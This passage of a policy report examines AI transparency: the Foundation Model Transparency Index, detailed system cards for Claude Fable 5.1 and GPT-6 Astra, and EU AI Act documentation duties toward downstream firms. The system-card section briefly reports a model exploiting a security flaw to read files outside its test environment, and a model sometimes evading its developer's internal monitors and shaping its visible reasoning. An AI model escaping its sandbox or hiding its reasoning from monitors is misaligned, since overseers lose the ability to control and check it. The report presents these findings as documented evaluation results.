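
Wan and colleagues also compare companies by what they sell. They call a developer enterprise-focused if it offers its model for use in other companies' software but has no app of its own in Google's Play Store. Consumer-focused developers have only an app, and hybrid developers have both. The four enterprise-focused developers averaged 68 points, the seven hybrids 30, and the two consumer-focused ones, Meta and Midjourney, about 23.

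Enterprise-focused companies scored higher on transparency than the rest. One likely reason is that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product, and want assurances before they do. The difference was greatest for data, computing power and other inputs, where enterprise-focused companies earned around five times as many points.

With only thirteen companies, a single one can change the result of a comparison, and IBM's score is far above the others. The following averages, worked out from the published scores, show how much depends on it:

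| Comparison | Average scores | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused companies and all others | 68 and 29 | 39 | 30 |
| Open-weight and closed models | 50 and 35 | 15 | 4 |
| Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice and non-signatories | 45 and 34 | 11 | 4 |
| Frontier Model Forum members and non-members | 38 and 42 | −4 | 4 |

Only the first gap stays large when IBM is excluded. Who wrote the reports doesn't explain most of that gap. All four enterprise-focused companies wrote their own, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose average score of 36 was 32 points below that of the enterprise-focused group.

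Even so, the comparison can't show that business customers caused the difference. Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, slightly less than Google. The other three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, don't make the most capable models, so they may have fewer secrets to lose and more reason to compete on trust. Several other companies that sell to businesses, including Adobe, Cohere and Microsoft, declined to take part, and their scores might have lowered the average. One company told the team that this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

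Open weights seem to make less difference to disclosure than they once did. *Looking Beyond the Black Box* (Iyer, 2023) reported that in the first edition of the Index, developers of open models earned 53 per cent of the points for disclosing the inputs to their models, against 9 per cent for developers of closed ones. Two of the three open developers in that edition, Hugging Face and Stability AI, were not in the 2025 Index. Among the nine companies in the 2025 Index that did not focus on enterprise customers, the three with open models scored an average of 30 and the six with closed models an average of 28.

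Some of open developers' remaining advantage follows automatically from releasing the weights. Anyone who downloads them can see the model's size and much of its design, so the developer gives up nothing by stating them. All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for basic information about the model, while six of the eight closed ones earned none. Most open developers were nearly as secretive as closed ones about training data, which the weights don't reveal.

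The largest American developers cluster in the middle of the Index, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scoring between 31 and 46. All five belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

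Companies with similar totals can also have made different choices. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Anthropic and Meta on only 65, when chance alone would produce about 51. All five did worse than other companies on the inputs to their models and slightly better on what happens after release, where many of the points are for written policies. Large companies can write such policies easily and without revealing much to rivals. Regulators and customers often expect them as well, so the pattern doesn't show which of these reasons matters most.

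Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of scores that transparency depends more on the priority a company gives it than on industry-wide pressures. But companies don't all face the same pressures. In the invented market, developers that reason in exactly the same way still make different choices because they have different things to disclose.

### Whether buyers can demand more

According to Iyer, the first edition of the Index recommended that deployers press developers for more information. Developers earn most of their revenue from products and services that others build on their models, so these customers should have some bargaining power.

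A minority of buyers could be enough to make a developer disclose. In the invented market, when disclosure costs 25, the developer with quality 60 stays silent because it earns 40 that way and only 35 by disclosing. If more than an eighth of buyers refused to deal with silent developers, it would earn less than 35 by staying silent and would disclose.

In practice, some buyers are better able to insist on disclosure than others. A government or a large bank can negotiate directly with a developer. The screening firm, which may have no contract with the developer, is in a much weaker position. Its best chance may be to act together with other small customers or to ask its cloud platform to negotiate for them.

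Even a powerful buyer may not get a developer to publish much. The buyer usually wants the information for its own use, so the developer can supply it under a confidentiality agreement and keep it from rivals. This satisfies both of them but leaves smaller customers and the public without the information.

This privacy also makes the strategy hard to assess, because outsiders seldom see what buyers ask for or get. Anthropic softened its data-retention rules in 2026, which suggests that large customers can influence a developer's terms. But the concession gave them more control over their own data and no new information about the model.

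Buyers also have little reason to ask for information that only other people need. An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants may demand error rates and advance notice of changes to the model, but it has less interest in what data workers earn or in information that rejected applicants could use to challenge their ranking. A legal duty may be the only way to obtain that kind of information.

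Dranove and Jin find research support for the idea that such duties can increase competition and benefit consumers, often at the expense of companies' profits. They also warn that published hospital scores may have encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and that a drug company required to publish every study of side effects might run fewer such studies. A law that made developers publish any tests they had run on CVs would have the same weakness, since a developer could comply by running none. To be useful to the screening firm, the law would have to require the tests as well.

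## Public documents about a model

Most of what a developer tells the public about a particular model is in a document published at release or soon afterwards. The first such documents were a page or two long. Some are now more than 200 pages, but readers still may not find the fact they need.

### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a similar document for models. System cards came into use in the early 2020s, and OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023.

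| Document | Main contents | Question it tries to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why someone gathered the data, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, suitable uses, distribution, upkeep | Is this dataset right for my purpose? |
| Model card | Basic details, intended uses and uses to avoid, training and test data, results for different groups and conditions, ethical concerns, caveats | How well does this model work, and for whom? |
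| System card | No fixed list; usually an outline of training, tests of abilities and dangers, and an account of the safeguards | Is the model, with its safeguards, safe enough to release? |

Model cards suited models that did one job. One example in the 2019 proposal was a model that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. For that model, error rates by age and sex gave users much of what they needed. A foundation model does many jobs, and its behaviour also depends on the instructions and filters the developer adds. System cards cover those instructions and filters too, though people often call them model cards.

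The model card's fields are only recommendations. *Position* (2026) compares several documentation formats and notes that model cards recommend separate results for different groups of people but rarely show how much results vary with a model's settings or from run to run. It proposes a "Fairness Card" that would require both.

### A standard report, borrowed from social media

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) draws its remedy for secrecy from the experience of social media companies, which had already faced complaints about it. In 2010 Google began to publish figures on government requests for user data and content removal. The figures showed, for example, that Brazil had made 398 requests to remove more than 19,000 items, and that Google had complied with 68 of the requests. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and 88 had done so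 by 2021. New voluntary reporting then fell steeply, and by early 2024 X had stopped updating its transparency page.

The paper draws six principles from these reports, some from what they did well and some from what they lacked:

| Principle | What it asks of a company | Did social media reports follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | Put the information in one predictable place | Yes |
| Structure | Arrange it under set headings that answer specific questions | Yes, though the headings were broad |
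| Context | Explain the figures to readers who don't know the product | Some did |
| Independent specification | Let someone outside the company decide what to include | No |
| Standardisation | Report the same items in the same form as other companies | No |
| Methodology | State how the company calculated each figure | Often not |

Because the companies chose what to report, they could select the matters on which they looked good. External requirements can reveal information that companies might otherwise leave out. In the first round of reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which specifies what large platforms must report, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English and at most two whose main language was Polish.

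For foundation models, the outside list would be the Index's original 100 indicators from 2023. A developer that withheld an item would keep its heading and, where possible, explain why, so readers could see what was missing. Developers would also post the report wherever customers obtain the model. The firm that screens job applicants could then find the report on its cloud platform without dealing with the developer.

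Bommasani and colleagues filled in an example report with public statements from nine developers, because most developers had disclosed less than half of the items on their list. They also compared the list with six laws, bills and voluntary codes of the time. The EU's AI Act overlapped with 30 items and a US executive order with five, while 57 items appeared in none of the six.

Such reports cost money to prepare, and some critics regarded the social media versions as marketing. A common format also doesn't ensure that the contents are true. Bernard (2024), in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, points out that outsiders will rarely be able to check the figures unless the law requires independent access or audits.

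The reports that companies write for the Index come closest to the proposal, but they appear only when the Index team asks for them.

### What readers can learn from one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a useful example because it is detailed. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted.

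Suppose the screening firm is considering Fable 5.1 and wants to know whether the model treats groups alike. The card gives results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test that covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and the model answered every question of this type correctly. When the text identified the person, the model was right 89.9 per cent of the time, and its errors leaned very slightly away from stereotypes.

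That is some reassurance about crude stereotyping, but ranking CVs is a different task. The firm would still have to test for itself whether the model gives the same score to two CVs that differ only in the name.

The firm would also learn little about how the model handles CVs in Polish. Anthropic warns that the model's output quality varies by language. It reports an average of 94.0 per cent on a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, but the result in any one of them could be weak. Its main tests of harmful requests used seven languages, not including Polish.

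The card does disclose that an older Claude model may answer when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. The firm might not have thought to ask about this. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters still block some harmless requests, so the firm should check whether CVs from security specialists trigger them. If they do, a different model might be scoring those applicants.

For many of Anthropic's tests, the card gives the number of attempts, the effort setting, the tools available and the model that graded the answers. Anthropic often explains why it altered a public test. For example, it left out 34 of the 200 tasks in one programming test because the original programs failed too many of the checks.

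Repeating the tests would be harder. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics test, and it describes the corrected version as internal. Many of its life-science tests are unreleased. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, although organisations such as Artificial Analysis and the ARC Prize Foundation ran some independently.

A member of the public could start with the summary, which includes some unflattering findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". An outside tester saw the model exploit a security flaw to read files beyond its test environment. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time without added instructions, with a margin of error of 14 points. On Anthropic's website, where the company adds standing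 instructions, the figure was 94 per cent. Someone who uses the model through another company's app can't tell which figure is closer to their case.

An author can't tell from the card whether the training data included her books. The card describes the data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and material that other models generated. It names Anthropic's web crawler but doesn't list the sites the crawler visited. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed their size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model's data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering.

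The Anthropic card is 200 pages long, which is itself an obstacle. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the discussion site LessWrong, helps by concentrating on what has changed since earlier cards, but it assumes some familiarity with system cards. A rejected job applicant who read the whole card would still not learn why the tool ranked him 212th.

### Why test scores need their methods

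Small differences in method can considerably change the test scores in a system card, so scores that look comparable may not be. Bommasani and colleagues report that when Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it used 32 examples and step-by-step reasoning for Gemini, but five examples and ordinary prompting for GPT-4. The prompting could therefore account for part of any gap between the scores. They also cite research in which the ranking of models changed with the version of the software used to run MMLU.

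The Fable 5.1 card gives a more recent example from OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. When Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, Fable 5.1 scored 69.0 per cent and Mythos 5, from the previous generation, scored 67.1. Databricks, the company behind the test, supplied the documents as images and got 57.9 per cent from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Other differences in set-up may have contributed, but this gap of about nine points is far larger than the two points between the generations. A firm that receives scanned CVs would need to know whether the developer had run the test with text or images.

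Scores also depend on what counts as success. On a set of 1,235 legal tasks, Fable 5.1 met 90.81 per cent of the marking criteria on average, but met every criterion on only 19.09 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic published both figures, but a company could make the same work look excellent or poor by publishing only one.

The Fable 5.1 card also doesn't establish, for at least one test, how much the training data overlapped with the questions, a gap that Wan and colleagues found at every company in the Index. Anthropic gave the model 49 mathematics problems that came from summaries of research papers posted in June 2026, and the model's training data also runs up to June 2026. Anthropic states that the training data may have included some of those summaries and that it has not checked.

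On these problems, without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73. With only 49 problems, that lead is small:

(0.9133 − 0.8673) × 49 ≈ 2.3 problems

Mythos 5.1's lead would have disappeared if the training data had revealed the answers to three problems it would otherwise have got wrong. Anthropic deserves some credit for raising this possibility, since readers might not have noticed it. But only Anthropic has the training data, so nobody else can check whether this happened.

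Anthropic took more care over cheating during a test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for signs that the tested model had found the answers online. Neither step would show whether the tested model had learned the answers in training.

### Studies of many documents at once

Most models come from smaller developers that don't have teams to write system cards. Thousands of these developers post their models on Hugging Face with model cards they write themselves. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 of these cards, following an earlier study of about 32,000 by Liang and colleagues.

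More than 90 per cent of the 100 cards covered the model's design, its test measures and the computing power it needs. About 65 per cent mentioned safety tests, and about 60 per cent mentioned bias or uses to avoid, though often superficially. Only about 20 per cent mentioned interpretability.

The cards also had no common format. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, information about evaluation under 52, and even licence terms under eight. This variety makes it hard to compare hundreds of models automatically, though a person can guess that two headings mean the same thing.

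The same paper describes an automatic system for scoring documentation. For each topic, the system searches the web for what a developer has published about a model. Three language models then separately rate the information as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority rating is used. Topics are weighted differently, and serious risks and safety tests account for 45 of the 100 points. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars.

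Deceptive behaviour, false statements ("hallucinations") and child safety are each worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. Because information was missing or thin, the models lost 148 points (74 per cent) on deceptive behaviour, 124 (62 per cent) on false statements and 116 (58 per cent) on child safety.

xAI was among the companies that scored about 80 per cent in the automatic system, but it scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Index. The scores differ partly because the two measure different things. xAI's document for its Grok 4.1 model concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which carry many points in the automatic system. Much of the Index covers topics that carry few or no points in that system, such as data workers, energy and usage.

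The automatic system's low cost makes it attractive for checking many models, but three language models can give the same wrong answer. The paper also describes 23 scored topics, while its table of weights lists 36. The broad finding that developers document technical details better than safety is more dependable than any one company's score.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer project, combines test results from leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs into one record, because readers often can't tell whether two scores are comparable or where a figure came from. It draws on a review of 52 papers and interviews with ten people who use such results. The tool covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. It shows whether others could reproduce a result, how complete the documentation is, where the score came from and whether readers can fairly compare it with others. The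 project found systematic gaps in what developers report.

Fairness Cards and Evaluation Cards add to a long list of formats. Mamirov and colleagues would prefer a core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields added to existing documents, rather than another complete framework, which developers might be slow to adopt. The screening firm could use these fields to draw up a shortlist by filtering out models with no published test for bias. The fields would be less useful for judging the quality of the published tests.

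### Corrections, additions and advertising

A document that arrives after a customer has chosen a model is of limited use, which is why critics objected to the delay in Google's document on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A document published on time may still change. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times that month. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly. Anyone who used the original scores to choose a model for a health service during those 19 days relied on wrong figures.

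Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. It had put the wrong model's name on figures in three places and given the wrong effort setting for one result. It recorded the changes in a log at the front of the document. This is good practice, but it only helps readers who check the document again, and a customer who saved the first version has no reason to suspect that it is out of date.

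OpenAI also added information about other products to the Astra card. An appendix dated 22 September covers the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a later one covers an agent product called dots. Someone looking for GPT-6 Luna's safety tests has to know that they are in an appendix to another model's card.

Readers can't reliably follow a model's progress by comparing old and new cards, either. Anthropic notes that many results for its earlier models differ from those in previous cards because it has updated the tests. OpenAI gives a similar warning, and it has dropped two tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models score close to the maximum. These changes are sensible, but they leave readers dependent on the comparisons the developer chooses to include in its latest card.

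Developers publish these documents just when they are trying to sell the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The system card supports part of this claim with evidence that Astra respects limits on its authority better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also reports that Astra has become harder to monitor, which a customer who read only the announcement's opening line would not learn. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and in tests where it is told to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeds.

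The card also contains some advertising. In the change log, OpenAI describes dots as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". Readers can easily discount a phrase like that, but they have more trouble accounting for the developer's choice of which test results to include, because they can't see the ones it left out.

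## What downstream developers must be told

Firms that build products on foundation models have legal duties that few public system cards help them meet, so EU law requires developers to give these firms certain information directly. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

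### What the screening firm has to find out

From December 2027, the firm that screens job applicants will have to show that its tool meets the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) break those requirements down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for makers of recruitment tools. They worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They assume that the toolmaker, like the screening firm, uses another company's model without training it further.

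Many of the questions concern the toolmaker's own choices, such as which parts of a CV it expects to predict job performance. Others depend on the model. The toolmaker has to say which languages the tool supports, which changes or failures in the model could make scores inconsistent, and whether it can see every step in calculating a score, including the steps that other companies' components perform.

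The firm can answer some of these questions by experiment. If it deletes one section of a CV at a time and records how the score changes, it learns what the model responds to. For other questions, Punzi and colleagues suggest using the developer's model card as evidence. With an open model, the firm could also analyse which parts of the text most influenced the result.

Schnurr lists what a supplier might share to help with each of the same duties. For accuracy, it could explain how performance varies between settings and what makes it worse. For data quality, it could describe its checks for bias and any gaps it knows of. Once the tool is on sale, the firm would also need to hear about serious incidents in other products that use the same model, because it can't discover them alone.

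### What the AI Act guarantees

Under Article 53(1)(b), quoted on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must write certain information, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. Because the duty covers companies that only "intend" to do so, the screening firm can ask for the information before it commits to a model.

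The information has to pass two tests. It must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to comply with the Act. It must also contain at least the items in a list, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* page reproduces. The list covers some of the screening firm's needs much better than others:

| What the firm needs to know | Is it in Annex XII? | Can the firm find out alone? |
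|---|---|---|
| Whether it may use the model to rank applicants | Yes, in the acceptable-use policy | Yes, if the policy is public |
| How long a CV the model can read | Yes, as the maximum size of inputs | Yes |
| What it needs to connect the model to its product | Yes, including instructions and tools | Partly |
| Where the training data came from | Yes, with its type and how the developer curated it | No |
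| How well the model reads Polish | No | Yes, with enough Polish CVs |
| Whether it treats different groups' CVs alike | No | Yes, by testing its own tool |
| Which risks the developer tested for, and the results | No | Only what the developer has published |
| When the model will change | No, only its release date | Only after the change |

The annex also requires developers to disclose the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence and methods of distribution, but not test results. Article 53 requires them to record their evaluation results in a separate file for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Punzi and colleagues criticise this division because the downstream firm has to prove that its tool is accurate.

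The firm can use the first of the two tests to argue for more information. If it doesn't know that a model misreads Polish qualifications, it hardly has a good understanding of the model's limitations, even if the developer has supplied every item in the annex. But the Act doesn't say whether a developer must evaluate the model further to fill such a gap. It also makes the whole duty subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

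### The Model Documentation Form, recipient by recipient

The Code of Practice makes the duty more specific for developers that sign it. Its Transparency chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, includes the Model Documentation Form. Signatories must have documented all the information listed in the Form by the time they put a model on the EU market, but they may use a different layout.

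Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) explains that developers must give downstream developers the items marked for them without being asked, whereas the AI Office has to request information. The table compares the Act's minimum for downstream developers with further items the AI Office can request, as listed in *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models by Dalerci, Michael and colleagues.

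| Subject | Minimum for downstream developers | What the AI Office can also request |
|---|---|---|
| Release and licence | Release date, methods of distribution, licence | Licences for other released material, such as training code |
| Model properties | Architecture, number of parameters, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended tasks, suitable types of AI system, means of integration | Little more |
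| Training process | Nothing specific | Main stages, techniques and assumptions |
| Data | Type, provenance and methods of curation | Checks for illegal or otherwise unsuitable material, and steps against bias |
| Computing and energy | Nothing | Computing power and energy used in training, and how the developer measured the energy |

National authorities can obtain items from the Form only through the AI Office, and only when their work strictly requires it. The Code's main example is an authority checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. A regulator examining the screening tool could therefore read about the developer's steps against bias in the training data, while the firm legally responsible for the tool might never see that part of the Form.

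Signatories also promise to publish contact details for questions from downstream developers and the AI Office. Google, for example, has a help page called *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, where enquirers first select their role.

If the documentation isn't enough, a downstream developer can ask a signatory for more information. The signatory must supply it if the developer needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time and, except in exceptional circumstances, no later than 14 days after receiving the request.

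When a signatory updates its documentation, it must keep the earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. These could matter if, for example, an applicant went to court in 2030 over a ranking from 2028. But under the Code, signatories only have to give downstream developers the most recent version, so the screening firm should save a copy of each version it receives.

Trade secrets limit what the firm can obtain, and the firm must keep the Form confidential, which restricts how it can use the information it receives. It also has to give the employer instructions that describe the tool's limitations. Before copying a statement about the model from the Form into those instructions, the firm would have to find out whether the developer regarded that statement as secret.

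### How the firm would make a request

Suppose the firm has read the documentation for its chosen model and found nothing about Polish. It looks up the developer's contact address and sends three questions, each tied to one of its own duties:

1. To assess accuracy, it asks whether the developer has tested how well the model extracts information from Polish documents, and with what results.
2. To assess the risk of discrimination, it asks whether the developer has tested the effect of changing only the name on a CV.
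3. To keep its scores consistent, it asks how far in advance the developer announces changes to this version of the model.

Questions like these are harder to refuse than a request for "all information about bias". Schnurr argues that suppliers should only have to answer requests needed to meet a specific legal duty, because broad requests are burdensome to answer and could delay legitimate ones. He would let a firm ask for more when the component has a greater influence on the risks of the finished system, and a model that reads and scores every CV has about as much influence as a component can have.

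Article 25(4) provides a second legal route. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies covered, as the European Commission's marked text shows. Under the Act, the parties decide the contents of the agreement, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. This route will be particularly useful for the third question, because the firm can ask for a promise of notice in the agreement.

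A signatory that receives the questions on 1 March should normally reply by 15 March. It might send full results, or a summary that leaves out the test material. It might also answer that it has never run the tests, in which case the firm would at least know that it had to run them itself before selling the tool.

### If the answer is inadequate

A downstream developer that gets no answer, or a useless one, can complain to the Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (31 July 2026) sets out the procedure. The firm fills in and signs a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, and emails the form to the AI Office in any official EU language. Under *Article 89*, it must identify the model developer's point of contact, describe the facts and say which provisions it believes the model developer has broken. It then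 receives a reference number.

It would help the firm to attach its questions and any replies to the complaint. The channel accepts only alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, and missing the Code's 14-day limit isn't in itself such a breach. The firm would therefore have to argue that, without the answer, it lacked the understanding that Article 53 is meant to ensure.

The channel also does not cover a supplier's refusal to sign an agreement under Article 25. National authorities are mainly responsible for overseeing high-risk systems such as the screening tool, and many countries have been slow to set up these authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

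Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A complaint could therefore have serious consequences for a developer, but it is less likely to get the firm its answer quickly, since the Commission's instructions set no deadline for a decision.

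Complaining also carries a commercial risk, and a small firm may hesitate to accuse the company whose model its only product depends on. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but it doesn't accept anonymous ones. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the model's developer can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a case.

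### When the firm fine-tunes a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as past CVs and recruiters' decisions. A firm that does enough of this legally becomes a developer, with its own duty to document the model. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

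Few firms will come near this. Suppose the screening firm fine-tunes IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 150 million tokens. By the rule of six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations

IBM reported 5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for the original training, and a third of that is about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The firm's fine-tuning would have to be about 26,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

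This calculation is possible because IBM published how much computing power it used in training, which most developers don't do. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the Commission recognises this difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed figures that a firm could use when it doesn't know the original amount: a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for a model with systemic risk. The Act uses that term for the most capable models, and presumes that it applies to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

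The threshold is only an "indicative criterion", as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, so a smaller modification that greatly changed a model's abilities could still raise questions. A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new data, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the firm takes on all the duties for such models.

Limiting the duty in this way keeps it manageable for the modifier, but the next company in the chain then needs two sets of documents, and the original developer's may be hard to get. Dalerci and colleagues found this problem in public documentation, where companies that had fine-tuned someone else's model typically described their own changes without repeating what the original developer had disclosed about data and computing. One such model, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, had the lowest transparency score of the 39 they examined.

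The screening firm would still have to document its fine-tuning even if it stayed below the threshold, because its tool is a high-risk system. It would have to show that the CVs it used for training were relevant and representative, and that it had checked them for bias.

### Open models

Developers of some open models don't have to provide the documentation. The exemption in Article 53(2) applies if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission adds in its FAQ that the developer must not make money from the model. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. Exempt developers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

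If the screening firm chose an exempt model, it would lose its right to the Annex XII information, and the Code's 14-day limit wouldn't apply. But it could examine the weights, run the model on its own machines and keep the same version for as long as it liked. For a firm with good engineers, that could be more useful than the missing documents, except those on training data.

Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement, exempts open-source suppliers but not those supplying general-purpose models. Read literally, the law relieves the developer of an open model of its duty to document the model for everyone, but still requires it to sign an agreement with each maker of a high-risk system that uses the model. It is hard to see how a developer that posts a model online and never learns who downloads it could do this. Schnurr proposes that the duty should apply only between companies that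 have a direct contract about the high-risk system. That would be practical, but a system maker without such a contract would have no one to ask about the model.

### Models rented through a cloud platform

The screening firm has no contract with the developer, but it should still have rights under Article 53, because those rights depend on its intention to build the model into a system. It can write to the developer's published contact, as any direct customer can.

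Schnurr compares two ways the written agreement could work. In the first, the firm makes a separate agreement with every supplier, including those it has never dealt with. In the second, which he recommends, the firm makes an agreement with the cloud platform, and the platform gets what it needs from the developer under their own contract. The second is simpler and uses existing relationships. But Article 25(4) specifies almost nothing about what a developer owes the platform, and each extra step adds delay and a chance for the platform to shorten or misunderstand the answer.

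The firm will have to keep the logs that its tool generates, so far as it controls them, but the model's own logs may exist only on the platform's servers. The developer's documentation can't provide those logs, so the firm needs its contract with the platform to include access to them.

The firm should also check that the developer offers the model in the EU. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer whose model others build into their systems remains responsible for the obligations that apply to models unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market.

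### Models that change without notice

A developer can change a model while customers are using it. If the new version scores CVs a little differently, an applicant who would have ranked 15th on Monday might rank 40th on Tuesday, even though neither the screening firm nor the employer has changed anything.

The Code requires signatories to update their documentation when they update a model, but its Transparency chapter contains no commitment to warn downstream developers in advance. The Commission's guidelines don't fill this gap because, according to Orrick, they treat a developer's own later changes as part of the same model, never as a new one. The computing threshold applies only to other companies' modifications.

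Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer has to request. Developers should send notice of model changes unprompted, because a downstream company can't ask about an update it doesn't know is coming. To do this, a developer would have to stay in touch with every downstream company, which is difficult if it reaches them through a platform.

In the meantime, the firm can protect itself with version control, a fallback for when the model fails, and monitoring for unusual results, as Punzi and colleagues suggest. For example, it could score the same 500 invented CVs every night and stop sending out rankings if the scores shifted. That would catch many changes within a day, though they could already have affected some applicants by then.

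### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies as full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer, and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Apple and Nvidia aren't on the list.

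Article 53 binds signatories and non-signatories alike. A company that hasn't signed must use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that it complies. For the screening firm, the main difference is that a non-signatory hasn't promised to publish a contact address or to answer within 14 days. The firm can still complain about inadequate information, but it has no agreed standard for judging the answer.

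Crowell & Moring point out that signing doesn't prove that a company complies. During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### What adopters find in practice

The most detailed evidence on documentation from an adopter's point of view comes from Bundesdruckerei, the German state printing company. Dalerci and colleagues work there and built MÖVE to help public bodies choose language models. In their experience, public bodies often choose models based on media coverage of new releases or a preference for models from a particular country.

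MÖVE includes a "transparency matrix" of 21 questions. Twenty come from the Model Documentation Form, and the last is whether the developer has signed the Code. The team looked for answers about 39 models from 13 organisations on official websites, in model cards and in technical papers. Each question was worth two points for clear information and one for partial information, for a maximum of 42. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 and averaged 26.9.

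| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% |
| Model identification | 93.6% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% |
| Use and deployment | 54.3% |
| Training and data | 48.4% |
| Computing and energy | 11.5% |

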